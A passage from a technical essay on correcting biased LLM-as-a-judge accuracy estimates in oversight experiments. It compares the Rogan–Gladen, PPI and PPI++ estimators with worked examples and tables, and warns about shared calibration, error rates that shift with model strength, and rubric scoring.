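[M(1 − M)/n + A²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − A)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / J².

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Lee and colleagues first add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

The sampling variance is divided by J², so a judge with a J of 0.5 multiplies the variance by four and doubles the width of the interval. A J of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 25.

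For an overseer who is right 70% of the time and a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the corrected score has a margin of about ±9 points when experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge marks 200 more. Using the experts' 200 labels alone gives a margin of ±6.4 points. The corrected score is more precise only when the judge can mark many more answers than the experts can. With unlimited answers for the judge to mark, its margin falls to ±4.5 points. AI overseers can provide thousands of answers, but experiments with human overseers often produce only a few hundred, and then it may be better to have experts grade them all.

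The correction also needs a good enough judge to be worth using. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and unlabelled answers are unlimited, it can beat using the labels alone only when J is above about 0.71. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

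In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, regardless of what that accuracy was. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy. On Chatbot Arena votes for six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

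### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the labelled answers are a random sample, they also show directly how often the overseer is right, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this information. It starts from the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones. For example, if the judge accepts 64% of the unlabelled answers and 65% of the labelled ones, and the experts accept 71% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 64 + (71 − 65) = 70%.

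A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

A = (experts' rate on labelled answers) + λ·(judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers).

The researcher chooses λ to minimise the variance. For a poor judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three. For right-or-wrong labels it matches maximum likelihood and the theoretical optimum. The table applies their variance formulas to an overseer who is right 70% of the time, with 200 random labels and unlimited unlabelled answers:

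| Judge | Labels only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.90, f = 0.05 (J = 0.85) | ±6.4 points | ±4.5 | ±4.0 | ±3.7 |
| s = 0.75, f = 0.25 (J = 0.50) | ±6.4 | ±12.0 | ±6.8 | ±5.6 |
| s = 0.60, f = 0.40 (J = 0.20) | ±6.4 | ±34 | ±8.5 | ±6.2 |

With the two weaker judges, Rogan–Gladen is much worse than ignoring the judge, while PPI++ never is. PPI++ also kept its advantage on real votes. Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes as the calibration set and J between 0.14 and 0.46. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

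*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, even the best debiasing estimator can at most halve the number of labels required. This limit will often apply when developers test oversight of their strongest systems.

Rogan–Gladen still has one advantage. Lee and colleagues show that it remains correct when the calibration set and the test have different shares of right answers, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose 50% of the calibration answers and 70% of the test answers are right. With the best judge in the table, Rogan–Gladen still gives 70%, but PPI gives 67% and PPI++ about 64%. PPI and PPI++ also need labels on a random sample of the test answers, while Rogan–Gladen can use an old calibration set. This is cheaper, but it tempts researchers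 to use one set for everything.

### One correction for two protocols

Suppose overseers are right 70% of the time under each of two protocols. Under the first, they see an AI system's arguments and copy its phrasing, so the matcher accepts 95% of their right answers. Under the second, they use their own words, and the matcher accepts 85%. The matcher also accepts 5% of wrong answers under both protocols.

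| | Copied phrasing | Own words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Match rate | 68% | 61% | 7 points |
| Corrected with the pooled recall of 90% | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Corrected separately | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The pooled correction subtracts the same f from both match rates and divides both by the same J, 0.85. The false gap of 7 points therefore grows to 7/0.85, or about 8.2 points. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that shared calibration always introduces this factor of 1/J. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help, because with a shared calibration set it reduces to the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

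A wrong result of this kind can also be statistically significant. Suppose each protocol yields 500 unlabelled answers to its own questions, and experts label 100 more from each. The pooled correction gives a gap of 8.2 points with a margin of error of 7.0, so the interval excludes the true gap of zero. Correcting each protocol separately with Rogan–Gladen gives a gap of zero on average, with a margin of 11.6 points. Applying PPI++ to each protocol separately reduces the margin to 8.4 points.

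To check whether the matcher treats both groups alike, and pool the labels if no difference appears, experts would have to label enough answers to calibrate each protocol separately. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 85% recall would require about 200 labeled answers from each protocol.

Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Two AI judges decided whether a model's reasoning led to the right answer on exam questions, without seeing its final answer. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

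| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing calibration between them. Shared calibration gave the wrong ranking with high confidence, and even PPI++ overstated the difference between the models. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been chance, but the shared correction still produced a false gap between the models. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J for both models as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

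### Error rates that change with the answers

Error rates also differ between AI systems, and they change as a system improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. Nearly all of them missed a larger share of errors when the solver was stronger. One judge detected 68% of a weaker solver's errors but only 17% of a stronger one's. Weak solvers tend to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong solvers often build a coherent, well-organised solution on an early mistake.

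Suppose that the judge whose rate fell to 17% accepts 95% of right solutions from both systems, and that the stronger system is right 80% of the time. The judge then accepts 93% of the stronger system's solutions. Correcting this with the weaker system's error rates gives 96%, which is further from the true 80%. The stronger system's own error rates would give 80%, but J has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12, so a usable interval would require very many labels.

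Judges also reject more correct solutions to hard problems. One reason, Zhou and colleagues found, is that judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results. On the hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39% of these false rejections.

A matcher with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, so its error rates may be more stable than those of a judge without one. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the error rates of both shift in a similar way, and the main evidence for this is Zhou and colleagues' work on judges without references.

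Li measured how such shifts affect comparisons between versions of a coding agent. Three AI judges read patches from 35 agents for 250 software issues, with the projects' tests as the reference standard. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted from 2% to 69% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the agent. Judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even when Li compared patches for the same issue. In 20 comparisons between a new version and an older one, the judges' uncorrected verdicts missed the true difference by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting them with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

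Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests, but this can hardly explain why the correction made the comparisons five times worse.

To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends having experts label both versions' current outputs on the same tasks. Adding the judge's verdicts then only slightly reduces the number of expert labels needed. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the verdicts made the interval for the difference between the versions only 5% narrower than with the labels alone. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference depends on a small number of tasks, and the judge can easily be wrong about those.

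Researchers have had little success in avoiding new labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proves that the difference in accuracy between two domains does not show whether a judge's calibration carries over. Another option is to let the error rates depend on a visible feature such as length, and Lee and colleagues suggest calibrating short and long answers separately. This is safer than subtracting a supposed preference for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this subtraction on machine-written summaries, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores, and the judge's recovery of the top summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

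### Correcting a rubric one criterion at a time

With a rubric, one can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each criterion separately, using the judge's error rates for that criterion, to get the share of answers that really meet it. Multiplying each share by the criterion's points and adding the results gives the corrected average score. This average stays correct even if the judge's errors on different criteria coincide, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. Coinciding errors do make the average more uncertain, so its interval has to allow for them.

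A rule that requires every criterion is more fragile. Suppose half the answers meet both of two criteria and the other half meet neither. A judge never rejects a criterion that an answer meets, but accepts an unmet one 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, 52% of answers appear to pass. If it always makes both errors together, 60% do. Correcting the pass rate on the assumption of independent errors gives these results:

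| | Errors independent | Errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that really meet both criteria | 50% | 50% |
| Uncorrected pass rate | 52% | 60% |
| Corrected pass rate | 50% | 62.5% |
| Corrected share meeting each criterion | 50% | 50% |

When the errors coincide, the correction makes the estimated pass rate less accurate. It also gives an impossible result, since 62.5% of answers cannot meet both criteria when only 50% meet each one. Such a result is a reason to drop the assumption of independence. Researchers can instead have experts decide whether whole answers pass, and calibrate the judge's final pass-or-fail verdict as if it were a single criterion. The resulting error rates hold only for answers with a similar pattern of omissions, because a judge is more likely to pass an answer that lacks one element than one that lacks five.

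Correcting errors one criterion at a time also takes many labels. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single question, so nobody can estimate a separate error rate for each. Pooling similar criteria helps, but it hides the few that a judge nearly always gets wrong, like the handful of checklist elements that accounted for many of the errors in Zhu's experiment.

A judge's error rates can also shift during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited to the model, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. Correction can fix a judge's verdicts on the rubric's criteria but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

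### What to report when the correction is unreliable

Researchers may know only roughly how often a matcher errs. They can then report a range. Suppose that in the two-protocol example they know only that the matcher accepts 85% to 95% of right answers and no more than 10% of wrong ones, and that the rates may differ between protocols. Putting the extreme values into the formula gives

- 68% to 80% for the protocol with copied phrasing;
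- 60% to 72% for the protocol where overseers use their own words.

The ranges overlap, and sampling error would widen them further, so the match rates do not show which protocol is better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more formal method, which builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let those rates vary between kinds of output.

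When researchers are unsure what should count as right, rather than how accurate the matcher is, it is more useful to repeat the scoring under several defensible rules. They might score numerical answers with and without a tolerance for rounding, and count partly right answers first as right and then as wrong. If the same protocol scores best under every rule, the choice among them doesn't affect the conclusion. Otherwise, the report should give each result with the rule that produced it.

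Comparing several judges can also expose a disputed standard. In Li's tests with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the official score. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, since models often make the same mistakes.

A small audit by experts is usually the best use of a limited budget. They should not know which protocol produced an answer or what the matcher decided. Suppose the matcher accepts 645 of 1,000 answers. Experts check 50 acceptances and 50 rejections, chosen at random within each group, and find that 49 of the acceptances and 10 of the rejections are right. The estimated accuracy is

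0.645 × 49/50 + 0.355 × 10/50 ≈ 70%,

with a margin of about 5 points. This doesn't rely on error rates from any other set of answers, although each protocol needs its own audit. Simply pooling the 100 labels and computing s and f from them would give wrong rates, because the sample contains too many rejections.

If there is also an independent verdict, such as a test result or a second matcher, auditors can learn most about the causes of error from cases where the two verdicts disagree. They should still check some cases where the verdicts agree, because both may be wrong. Li's audit of the coding judges covered both kinds of case, although its auditor was another AI model. For each agent, it sampled up to five failing patches that most judges had accepted and up to five passing patches that most had rejected. It also sampled up to two failing and up to two passing patches on which all the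 judges agreed with the tests. The auditor saw the official fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.
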